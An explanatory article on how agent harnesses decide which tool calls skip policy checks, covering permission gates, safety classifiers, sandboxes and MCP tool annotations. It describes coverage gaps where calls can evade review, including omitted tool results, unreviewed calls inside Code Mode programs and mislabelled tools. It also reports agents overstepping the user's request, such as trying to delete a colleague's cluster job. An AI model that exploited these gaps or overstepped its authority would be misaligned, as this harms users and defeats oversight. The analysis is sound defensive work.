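# How agent harnesses decide which tools are safe and exempt from policy checks

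## What a harness is, and what it means to exempt a tool from checks

An agent harness is the program that lets a language model act on a computer. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness gives it a set of tools, runs the ones the model selects, and returns the results. One tool might read a file, and another might run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model and harness together make up an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer between a model and its environment, which excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, such as a codebase. Two well-known harnesses for programming are Claude Code, which Anthropic builds around its Claude models, and Codex, which OpenAI builds around its GPT models.

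A harness also has a permission gate, which determines whether each of the model's requests runs at once, waits for a check, or never runs. An agent with a shell can delete files, publish documents and stop other people's computations, so the gate can allow harm if it wrongly treats a request as harmless.

The harness affects what a model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how often its models compromised computer systems outside their task. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran in the production harness, with its standing instructions, instead of the research set-up. The figure comes from one evaluation by the developer, and Gertler and colleagues warn against assuming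 that the harness would improve safety by the same factor elsewhere.

### One request through the loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to use them. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Other code has to carry out the request, because the model never runs anything itself.

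Suppose a user whose team shares a computing cluster types "cancel my stale job". The request goes through the following steps, which match the cycle that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for Claude Code and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes for Codex.

1. The harness sends the model the user's message, the conversation so far and the definitions of the tools.
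2. The model answers with a tool call. It names the shell tool and gives, as the argument, a command that lists the jobs on the cluster.
3. The gate lets this call through. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation: four jobs, say, with their names, owners and ages.
4. The model picks job 4127, which has sat idle for nine days, and issues a second tool call. It names the shell tool again, this time with a command that cancels 4127.
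5. The gate rules on the second call. If the call runs, the cluster stops the job and the harness returns the confirmation. If the gate refuses, the model receives the refusal in place of a result, and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.
6. Once the model writes a reply that contains no tool call, the loop ends.

Job 4127 may belong to a colleague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic classifies such cases as overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would have approved.

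### Where a check can sit

A harness could examine the second call at four points: the name of the tool, the arguments, the running process and the result.

The tool's name is the easiest thing to check, but it is nearly useless for this request because the harmless listing and the risky cancellation both go through the shell tool. Names are more informative when tools are narrow. If a tool can only read files, its name gives a gate most of the information it needs.

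The arguments distinguish the two calls, since one command lists and the other cancels. But the text of the command contains the number 4127 and not the owner of the job. A command's text also doesn't show everything a program will do once it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives an example in which a user told Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The classifier, a second model that approves or blocks proposed calls, allowed the command because it was what the user had requested. The tool, a compiled program, deployed the project but also overwrote one of the source files.

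A check on the running process would have had that overwrite as evidence. Such a check can confine the process, or it can record what the process changes and show the record to whoever decides. Both approaches deal with a call's effects, meaning what it changes, reveals or sends, regardless of the tool's name.

The result comes last, and Claude Code scans it for planted instructions before the model reads it. This protects the model's next step but can't undo the cancellation of job 4127. Claude Code can restore local files it has edited from snapshots, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this protection doesn't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. A check on cancelling a cluster job is therefore useful only if it runs before the job is cancelled.

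Some tool calls run before the user's side can check them. When a developer turns on Anthropic's web search, for example, Anthropic's servers run the searches and have usually finished before the developer's program receives the response, so a gate in that program can withhold the tool altogether but can't stop a particular search.

### Exempt calls, gated calls and the four deciders

An exempt call runs without review by a person or a classifier, while a gated call must first be approved by a person, a classifier or a rule that checks its content. Harnesses exempt calls because review takes time and money. A classifier, for example, adds a round trip to a model before the tool can run. Exemptions also reduce the number of prompts people have to review, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

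Four kinds of decider do the sorting, and most harnesses combine them.

A fixed list comes with the product. Claude Code, for example, has a built-in set of shell commands that it treats as read-only, meaning they change no state. The set includes commands that list a directory or print a file, and users cannot edit it, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. A fixed list can also withhold approval. No stored permission will approve a command that Claude Code recognises as an attempt to delete the user's home directory.

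User rules cover cases the vendor did not foresee, such as the commands of a particular cluster. The user in the example might tire of approving the job listing and store an allow rule, which approves every call that matches a pattern. Matching calls are then exempt, and nobody checks them individually. Rules can also require the user's approval for a call or forbid it.

The user sees a prompt with the proposed command and accepts or declines it. For job 4127, the user may be the best-informed decider, since they probably know which jobs are theirs. That knowledge helps only if they read the prompt, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve nearly all prompts.

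The classifier decides in place of the person. Anthropic made it the default on several paid plans in August 2026 and later extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic removes the results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot sway the decision. In the example, the list of owners was a tool result, so the classifier receives the words "my stale job" and a command to cancel 4127, but nothing that connects the two. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge this limitation and accept it. Codex's checker, by contrast, reads shortened tool outputs and can run read-only queries of its own, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

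The model does not help decide what the harness permits. A user can write "never cancel other people's jobs" into the agent's instructions, which will influence what the model attempts, but the harness will still permit the same actions.

### The gate and the sandbox

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on what a running command can reach, for example which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. The gate decides whether a call runs, and the sandbox then limits what the call can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, treats the gate and the sandbox as separate controls that work together, and Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction.

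Sandboxes and approval policies fail independently, as Gertler and colleagues point out. A process can stay within its sandbox and still destroy something in the folder where it is allowed to work, which is a failure of permission. If a process has escaped its sandbox, a cautious approval policy cannot contain it. In the cluster example, the sandbox does little to settle whose jobs the agent may cancel. If it blocks the network, the agent can neither list jobs nor cancel them. If it allows a connection to the cluster so that the agent can list jobs, the agent can send a cancellation over the same connection, and a limit on network destinations does not distinguish one person's job from another's.

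Harnesses nonetheless use the sandbox as a reason to exempt calls. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that Codex's reviewing model does not run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows. This is reasonable where the sandbox actually limits the harm. But Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside suppliers, which usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to enforce their own limits.

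### Two error rates

A check's false negative rate is the share of unsafe actions it allows, and its false positive rate is the share of safe actions it blocks. If an agent proposes ten actions, four of them unsafe, and the check examines all ten, the false negative rate is the share of those four that it allows, and the false positive rate is the share of the other six that it blocks.

| | Allowed | Blocked |
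|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions (4) | 1 | 3 |
| Safe actions (6) | 5 | 1 |

The false negative rate is 1/4, or 25%, and the false positive rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The rates have different denominators, so neither determines the other. A low value of one means little alone, because a gate that blocked everything would have a false negative rate of zero.

Something close to this happened in an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who call the two quantities the miss rate and the false-block rate. They took requests recorded from Claude Code's checker and sent them to a stronger model. The stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second, more careful stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

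Both rates also depend on who decides what is unsafe. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that lists the objects the agent may modify for each task. An action counted as out of scope if it named any object not on the list. In the cluster example, cancelling the colleague's job would be out of scope and cancelling the user's own would be authorised, although the commands differ only in a number.

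A checker's error rate covers only the actions that reach it. Yang and colleagues make this explicit by defining an action as one call submitted to the checker. In the earlier example of ten actions, if two of the four unsafe ones are exempt and the classifier blocks the other two, its false negative rate is zero even though half of the unsafe actions have run. The error rate leaves out coverage, which is the share of relevant actions that the gate examines. Coverage of the unsafe actions here is two out of four.

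### Three ways to be wrong

Mislabeling a harmful call as safe exempts it from checks. Tools are easiest to label by name, but one name can cover calls with very different effects. The Unix command *find* searches for files, and one of its options also deletes the files it finds. Every label based on a name therefore depends on someone noticing such options. Claude Code lists *find* as read-only except when it is used to delete files, an exception that somebody at Anthropic had to know to make.

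A check can also misjudge a call that it examines. Yang and colleagues describe a request to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets, which didn't specify whose files. The agent proposed deleting some that belonged to another person, and the checker approved. When the researchers added to the request that only the user's own files could be deleted, the checker blocked the same action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. Missing information may therefore explain much of a classifier's apparent poor judgement, but not all of it, because the checkers still approved some of these actions after the researchers had spelled out the rules.

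Lastly, an action may occur at a point that a check does not cover. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the model writes a program that makes tool calls as it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, the classifier reviews the program once, before it starts, but not the calls inside it, although the user's rules still apply to those calls. Operating-system designers have long worked from the opposite principle, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. A better classifier would judge the program more accurately, but it would still not receive the individual calls.

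## How the published rules of current harnesses sort tool calls

Vendors describe most of their sorting rules in their user documentation. Five harnesses show the range in late 2026: Claude Code, Codex, Docker Agent (from the container-software company Docker), Vibe Code (from the French AI company Mistral) and the Cline SDK, a software kit for building agents. They have similar rules for reading files inside a project but differ more on edits, shell commands and tools that aren't on any list.

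Documentation is evidence of what a vendor intends at a particular version. It doesn't show how often a gate departs from its own rules, or what share of calls runs unreviewed in ordinary work. Even the intended rule can be unclear. In its engineering post on auto mode, the mode in which a classifier replaces the user, Anthropic says that repeated blocks end the process if the session has no user to ask. In a later reference page, Anthropic says that in such a run Claude Code blocks the action but the agent keeps working. Many of the rules also depend on the user's version, and Anthropic turns some of them on gradually.

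### Claude Code's decision order

A permission mode determines which calls Claude Code runs without asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six. In Manual mode only reads run unprompted, while a mode called bypassPermissions runs nearly everything and is meant for isolated containers and virtual machines. Auto mode sends some calls to the classifier and exempts others. Claude Code works through three steps, and the first one that matches decides the call:

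1. It applies the user's stored rules. Deny rules come first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules.
2. It approves read-only actions, and edits to files in the working directory, without further review.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier.

If the classifier blocks a call, the model usually receives the name of the rule that the call broke.

In the first step, a rule's type matters more than how specific it is. In Anthropic's example, a user forbids every command that starts with *aws* (Amazon's cloud program) but allows one subcommand that only lists files, and Claude Code still blocks that subcommand.

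Some calls need a further check even when an allow rule matches. Edits to protected paths go to the classifier. These paths include the folder where Git keeps a repository's state, the shell's start-up files and Claude Code's own configuration. Other programs later read or run many of these files, so editing one can change what those programs do. Claude Code also asks the user about reads from network paths, which point to files on other computers. On Windows, just looking up such a path can send the user's credentials to the other computer.

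When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule that approves every shell command or every use of the Python interpreter. Many users write such rules for convenience in Manual mode. Anthropic explains that if these rules stayed active, the most damaging commands would bypass the classifier, and it acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. Narrower rules stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive argument its author did not foresee, and offers a setting that suspends every shell allow rule in auto mode, which increases the classifier's coverage but slows commands down.

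To apply the read-only exemption in the second step, Claude Code parses each shell command and checks its options as well as its name. Most forms of *ps*, which lists running processes, count as read-only. In Manual mode, however, Claude Code asks the user first if an option could make *ps* print environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It also asks when it cannot fully parse a command, and always when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. According to Anthropic, even commands from the read-only set can wait for the classifier in auto mode.

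For Claude Code's own file-reading tools, the file's location matters more. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working directory. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, the prompt does not appear again, and later reads run unreviewed unless they involve a network path. Sessions with no user present, such as background sessions, run these reads without the prompt.

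### Why Anthropic exempts reads and project edits

The engineering post groups calls into three tiers and gives a reason for each.

The first tier contains a fixed list of tools that cannot change state, such as file reads, text search and code navigation, plus anything the user's own rules allow. The second contains writes and edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these because waiting for the classifier would slow routine coding, and because users can review the edits through version control. The third contains actions that could do real damage, which go to the classifier. These include shell commands, web requests, third-party tools, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task.

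The first tier exempts reads because they change nothing, but reads can still disclose information. A file can contain a password, and reading the file copies the password into the conversation. The agent would normally need a web request or a shell command to send it anywhere else, and both belong to the third tier. Exempting reads is therefore safe only to the extent that policy checks cover the calls that send data out.

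The reason for the second tier depends on the project using version control. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex checks for version control in the folder at launch, then recommends automatic editing if it finds it and read-only access if it doesn't. Claude Code's exemption covers the working directory with or without version control, although its snapshots of edited files give users another way to undo a change.

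### What the classifier reads and how it decides

The classifier works from a trimmed record of the session. The record includes the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start. Claude Code leaves out read-only lookups, the results of tool calls, and everything the agent writes in prose. It omits the prose so that the agent cannot argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a deletion.

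When Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results in the record, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. With only tool calls in the record, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Two features restore a little of the missing information. When a command would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code first runs `git status` itself and reports to the classifier whether any such work exists. Developers can also write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in the loop, to attach notes to a call's result. The classifier can read these notes. In the cluster example, a hook on the job listing could in principle add a note identifying the owner of job 4127.

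The classifier decides in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same record and reasons before it answers. Most calls pass the first stage, so Anthropic pays for reasoning only on the flagged ones, but a call that the first stage wrongly passes is not checked again.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a command by what it would do, not by how it is worded. A chain of commands counts as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents.

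Users and organisations can add rules of their own in ordinary prose. Anthropic ranks the classifier's rules in four tiers:

- Hard-deny rules block a call whatever the user has said.
- Soft-deny rules block a call unless something in the next two tiers overrides them.
- Allow rules make exceptions to soft-deny rules.
- An explicit request from the user overrides any soft-deny rule that still applies.

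A request counts as explicit only if it describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

The default rules also let an agent delete the exact cluster jobs that it created earlier in the session, but not tear down a resource that it did not create and that the user did not name. Anthropic thus uses whether the agent created a job as a substitute for who owns it. The classifier can find evidence of creation in the agent's earlier calls, but ownership usually appears only in results that it does not receive. Under these rules, the classifier should block the cancellation of job 4127 even if the job belongs to the user.

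Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code removes that message when condensing a long conversation to fit the model's input. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

When the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the call. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to prompting the user. Subagents follow the same decision order, but the classifier also reviews a subagent's task before it starts, because inside the subagent the main agent's instructions look like the user's. The classifier reviews the work again when the subagent finishes. If it finds a problem at that stage, Claude Code only adds a warning to the subagent's report, since the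 actions have already happened.

### One review for a whole program

In Code Mode, a single decision about the model's program applies to every tool call inside it. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* lists the feature as experimental.

Suppose the program lists the jobs on the cluster, selects those that have been idle for more than a week and cancels each one. The classifier receives the selection rule but not the job numbers, which the program gets only when it runs. In the normal loop, the classifier would receive each cancellation with its job number, though still without the job's owner. An ordinary shell script has the same problem, but Code Mode extends it to calls that the gate could otherwise have checked one at a time.

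The user's deny and ask rules do apply to calls inside a Code Mode program, but Anthropic cautions that Claude can run shell commands in forms that the rules do not match. A command that escaped a deny rule this way would not reach the classifier from inside the program, though in the normal loop it would unless something else exempted it.

Docker's *Code Mode* describes a similar feature in Docker Agent that replaces the agent's individual tools with a single tool that runs a script. The feature is meant to save time on tasks such as listing every open issue and then fetching the comments on each, which would otherwise need a call to the model for every step. It also gives a gate less information for sorting calls, since a rule that matches only the tool's name treats every script alike.

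### Docker Agent's three labels

Outside Code Mode, Docker Agent sorts calls by labelling each one. According to Docker's *Permissions*, a call is safe if it is a shell command on Docker's safe list, such as *ls*, or if it uses a tool that its author has annotated as read-only. A call is destructive if it is a shell command that Docker recognises as such, or if the tool's author has annotated the tool as destructive. Everything else is unknown. The user's rules come first. If none of them matches, the session's safety mode determines what each label means:

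| Safety mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Restricted | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Autonomous | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The last two columns are identical, so each mode treats destructive and unknown calls the same way. If Docker mislabels a destructive command as unknown, the mode's decision doesn't change. If Docker or a tool's author wrongly labels a call safe, the call becomes exempt in balanced and restricted modes. In strict and autonomous modes, the labels make no difference.

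If nobody has chosen a mode, tools marked read-only run automatically and all others require the user's approval. But the author of an agent's configuration can set the default mode to autonomous. A user who downloads that configuration and hasn't chosen a mode then gets an agent that runs every tool call without asking, except those that other rules or hooks catch. The user's choice always overrides the author's default. Docker advises users to review other people's configurations or set a mode in their own settings, and warns that permissions are not a security boundary for agents they do not trust.

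Users' own allow patterns can let through unsafe commands that a vendor's list is careful to exclude. Docker's example of a "safe shell agent" allows any command that starts with *find*, including those that use its option to delete files. In Claude Code, a general allow rule for *find* does not cover commands that use this option, so the user has to approve them separately.

### Tools that nobody has listed

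A fixed list cannot cover tools created after it was written, so every harness needs a default for unlisted tools. The Cline SDK has the most permissive default of the five. Developers can write a policy for each tool that sets whether the agent can use it and whether its calls need approval. If a tool has no policy, Cline enables it and approves its calls automatically.

An agent with no policies therefore runs every tool call without review, and a tool that a developer adds later is exempt until someone writes a policy for it. Cline tells developers to set policies explicitly for tools that need review. As a compromise, it suggests approving reads automatically and requiring approval for writes. Developers can also supply approval code that checks both which tool a call uses and what the call would do. Cline recommends approving everything automatically only when the developer fully trusts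 the agent or a sandbox limits it.

By contrast, the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for developers, lets the model use unlisted tools. If a call needs approval, the SDK checks the permission mode and then the developer's approval function. In the default mode, it denies a call that needs approval but doesn't get it.

In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer who puts a tool on the allow list may not realize that this bypasses any check they wrote for it in the approval function. Anthropic explains that the function never runs once an allow rule has approved a call. The TypeScript version of the SDK warns about some of these configurations. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook instead, because hooks run before the rules and can block a call that a rule would have approved.

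### What can override an exemption

In Vibe Code, users set each tool to "always", "ask" or "never". Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes two prompts that can appear even for a tool set to "always". Vibe asks before a tool reads or edits an .env file, which programmers commonly use to store passwords and keys, and before a tool accesses anything outside the working directory. Claude Code's default rules, by contrast, permit reading an .env file. Reading the file doesn't change it, so the two harnesses differ on whether revealing its contents justifies interrupting the user.

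Adding a path to a tool's allowlist removes both Vibe prompts for that path. When Vibe checks a shell command for paths outside the working directory, it looks only at the paths written in the command. Mistral warns that this check misses paths a script constructs as it runs, and recommends keeping the shell on "ask" if it must stay inside the directory.

Vibe also has an optional classifier called smart approve. Vibe first applies the user's rules and reuses any approval the user has already given for the same call in that session. The classifier then classifies the call based on the user's request and the tool's arguments. If it classifies the call as risky, Vibe first returns the reason to the agent so it can try something safer. If the agent keeps making risky calls, or the classifier cannot classify a call, Vibe asks the user.

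The order in which a harness checks its rules also determines what can override an exemption. Suppose a user allows every Git command but wants a prompt before any push, which sends changes to a shared repository. Claude Code prompts because it checks ask rules before allow rules. OpenAI's Codex also prompts, because it applies the strictest matching rule. Docker Agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so it runs the push without asking. A user who copied these two rules from Claude Code or Codex to Docker Agent could lose the prompt without noticing. To keep the prompt in Docker Agent, the user has to narrow the allow rule so that it doesn't cover pushes.

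A repository can contain settings for the harness, and whoever writes them could use them to exempt calls on other people's machines. Vibe ignores a project's settings until the user marks the folder as trusted. Claude Code's classifier ignores custom allow and deny rules in settings files inside the project, because Anthropic does not want a repository to supply its own exemptions. However, instructions in the project's CLAUDE.md influence both the classifier and the agent.

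### Codex and exemption by sandbox

Codex relies less on labels, because its sandbox limits what most commands can do. A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex must ask for approval. In the default preset, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the workspace without asking. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. The sandbox makes Git's folder and Codex's own configuration folder read-only, whereas Claude Code uses the classifier to decide whether to allow edits to such files.

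A stricter approval policy, "untrusted", does depend on labels. Under it, Codex runs only commands that it recognises as safe reads, and asks about any command that could change state or run other programs. Codex's source code lists some of these safe commands. In July 2025, OpenAI's *fix*, a small change to that code, added *nl*, which numbers the lines of a file, along with *true* and *false*, which do almost nothing. In the attached note, the contributor justified adding *nl* by citing GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse Unix programs, whose entry for *nl* contained nothing concerning. The safe label for *nl* therefore rests on one contributor's reading of the misuses that other people had documented by then.

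A user's allow rule removes more protection in Codex than in Claude Code. OpenAI specifies that a command matching an allow rule runs both outside the sandbox and without a prompt. Codex also treats a rule as an allow rule if the user leaves out the decision.

When a call does need approval, users can send the request to a reviewing model. The model decides, in place of a person, whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary, but the sandbox's limits stay the same. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox, turns on the reviewing model and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

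For tools from outside suppliers, Codex relies on their authors' annotations instead of the sandbox. It requires approval for any tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only.

| Harness | What carries the label | Who assigns the label | What happens to an unlisted tool or command | What can override the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Tools, shell commands with their options, file paths | Anthropic and the user | The classifier reviews it | Deny and ask rules, protected paths |
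| Docker Agent | Tools and shell commands | Docker for commands, tool authors for tools | Docker labels it unknown and the safety mode decides | User rules, the safety mode |
| Cline SDK | Tools | The developer | It runs without approval | An explicit policy, which can call the developer's approval code |
| Vibe Code | Tools, command prefixes, file paths | Mistral and the user | The current approval profile decides; the default profile asks about shell commands and other sensitive tools | Prompts for .env files and for paths outside the working directory |
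| Codex, default preset | Command prefixes and outside tools | The user for commands, tool authors for outside tools | A shell command runs inside the sandbox | Rules that prompt or forbid, destructive annotations |

### Three calls through Claude Code and Codex

Suppose an agent fixing a bug reads a source file in the project, edits it, and then runs the project's tests from the shell. The user has stored no rules. Claude Code is in auto mode with its optional sandbox off, and Codex is in its default preset.

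Both harnesses run the read without review. Claude Code finds no matching rule and approves the call at the second step because the tool cannot change state. Codex approves it because the preset permits reads. Claude Code also omits the read from the record it later sends to the classifier, so the classifier evaluates the test command without information about which file the agent read.

Claude Code and Codex also both run the edit without review, but they limit edits in different ways. Claude Code first checks whether the file is in the working directory and whether its path is protected. If the agent had tried to change Git's configuration instead, Claude Code would have passed the edit to the classifier, while Codex's sandbox would have refused the write.

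Claude Code does not recognise the test command as read-only, so it sends the command to the classifier, which decides based on the command and the rest of the trimmed record. If the classifier approves, the tests run with the access of the user's own account. Codex runs the tests without review, but its sandbox blocks network access and allows writes only inside the workspace. A test that deletes a file outside the workspace would succeed in Claude Code if the classifier failed to predict the deletion, but would fail in Codex. A test that deletes an unprotected file inside the workspace could succeed in both.

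The command that cancels job 4127 would go to a decider in either harness. Claude Code would send it to the classifier because it is a shell command that changes something. Codex would ask for approval because the command needs the network, and it would ask before the harmless command that lists the jobs for the same reason. If the user then allowed network access for the whole session, the cancellation could run without a prompt.

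## Labels supplied by the authors of tools

When the model calls an outside tool, Codex and Docker Agent use labels written by the tool's author to decide whether the call needs approval. The labels are part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to such tools. A program called a server offers the tools. The harness, called the client or host in the standard, fetches the list of tools and passes the model's calls to the server.

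Each tool on the list has a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The author can also add annotations. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) schema, four of these describe what the tool does:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, such as deleting or overwriting, and not only additions | True |
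| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The second and third matter only if the tool is not read-only.

Each default is the more worrying value. If an author publishes a tool called *archive_notes* with no annotations, a client that follows the schema has to assume that the tool changes things, that the changes may be destructive, that a second call may do more damage, and that the tool contacts the outside world. The author can get lighter treatment only by claiming that the tool is safe. With the opposite defaults, every tool written before annotations were added to the specification in March 2025 would have counted as harmless. The Cline SDK takes roughly the opposite approach by running tools that have no policy.

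### Why the specification calls them hints

Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rule settled a dispute that the protocol's maintainers recount in a March 2026 post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

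The specification doesn't define a trusted server. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. A user who installs a server therefore accepts all its labels, probably without having looked at them.

One argument for annotations is that it is hard to write fixed rules without them, because a gate otherwise has only an unfamiliar tool's name and free-text description. Annotations give every harness the same four true-or-false fields. A harness can skip the prompt for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one and safely retry an idempotent one after a failure. Another argument is that a tool's author knows the code better than the user does. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their labels and can base policy on them, for example by blocking open-world tools in any session that has read private data.

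The objection to these labels is that the party being judged writes them. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, as the maintainers acknowledge. Honest authors can also mislabel a tool by mistake. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, point out that MCP does not enforce consistency between a tool's documented behaviour and its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) warns against assuming malice when the two differ, since documentation can fall out of date. Both studies examined descriptions, but annotations have the same weakness because the same people write them and the protocol does not check them either.

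A gate can act on a warning label from any server, because a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt. It should accept a label that marks a tool as safe only when there is reason to trust the server, because a false one can exempt a harmful call from checks. Codex follows the first of these rules by letting a destructive label override a read-only one.

Annotations describe a tool, but the harm depends on the particular call and on what else the agent can do. In the maintainers' example, a tool that searches a user's email is fairly safe by itself, but less safe if the agent also has a tool that can send the results to a stranger.

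### A search tool that changes nothing

Suppose an agent is helping a programmer work out why a payment system keeps failing. One of its tools comes from an outside server and searches the web for error messages. The agent copies a line from the system's log into the query, and the line happens to include a customer's email address. The tool sends the query to a search company and returns useful pages.

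The search changed nothing on the programmer's computer, so the tool's author could reasonably set readOnlyHint to true and destructiveHint to false. Repeating the search does no harm, so idempotentHint can also be true. But the search company now has the customer's address. A read-only label describes what a tool modifies, not who receives its arguments or what it returns, which in this case is text that anyone could have put on a website.

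Only openWorldHint captures any of this. The schema gives web search as its example of an open world. The hint shows only that a tool interacts with outside parties, not whether it sends them anything private. The maintainers mostly suggest using it for incoming data, by having the client check the tool's output for untrusted content, though the client could also flag that the call crosses a trust boundary.

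The definition of read-only is a little uncertain. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the protocol's C# software kit, defines read-only tools as ones that don't create, update or delete data "in any system". Read literally, this would exclude a search tool if the search company logs queries. The schema refers only to the tool's environment, which an author could easily take to mean the user's own computer.

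Tool authors also disagree about what counts as the outside world. Outreach, a sales-software company, marks all its tools as open-world in *Tool Annotations* because they contact its own backend. That is a defensible reading, but if every tool on a server has the same label, a gate cannot use the label to tell a tool that searches the public web from one that looks up a record in the company's database.

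Several harnesses would exempt the search. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source harnesses and software kits handle MCP calls by default. Codex skips the prompt if a tool is labelled read-only and not destructive, so openWorldHint makes no difference in this case. VS Code also skips the prompt for read-only tools, as does Docker Agent in balanced mode. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent data from leaking. If the call is exempt, the programmer has no chance to notice the address before it is sent.

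### Proposals for more labels

Much of the current work on annotations starts from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, follow it, and send the private data out. No existing hint corresponds exactly to any of the three.

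MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal on the protocol's discussion board to add *sensitiveHint* for tools that access private data, *egressHint* for tools that can send data externally, and *reversibleHint* for tools whose effects can be undone. For untrusted content, the maintainers discuss a label along the lines of *seesUntrustedData*. Once a tool with that label had run, the client could treat the whole session as tainted and require more approvals.

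A more ambitious draft, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, labels the data as well as the tools. According to the summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a server could mark an individual result as private or sensitive, and rules would keep that marking attached as the data moved through a session. In the payment example, the tool that read the log could mark its result as private. The harness would then have a reason to stop the search, even though the search tool's own labels hadn't changed. Draft code for the proposal, which kapil8811 submitted for review in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, also covers where data comes from, where it goes, and whether it includes credentials or health records.

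In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to compare such proposals, of which it counted six. The four on the group's agenda were all drafts. The group can only recommend changes to the specification. It also planned to consider whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which would help with tools whose effects depend on their arguments.

More labels would fill the gap in the search example, but the server would still supply them. A malicious server could leave out `egressHint` as easily as it can set `readOnlyHint` to true. The maintainers recognise this and ask whether each proposal would still be useful if some servers got the label wrong. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

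### How many tools carry labels

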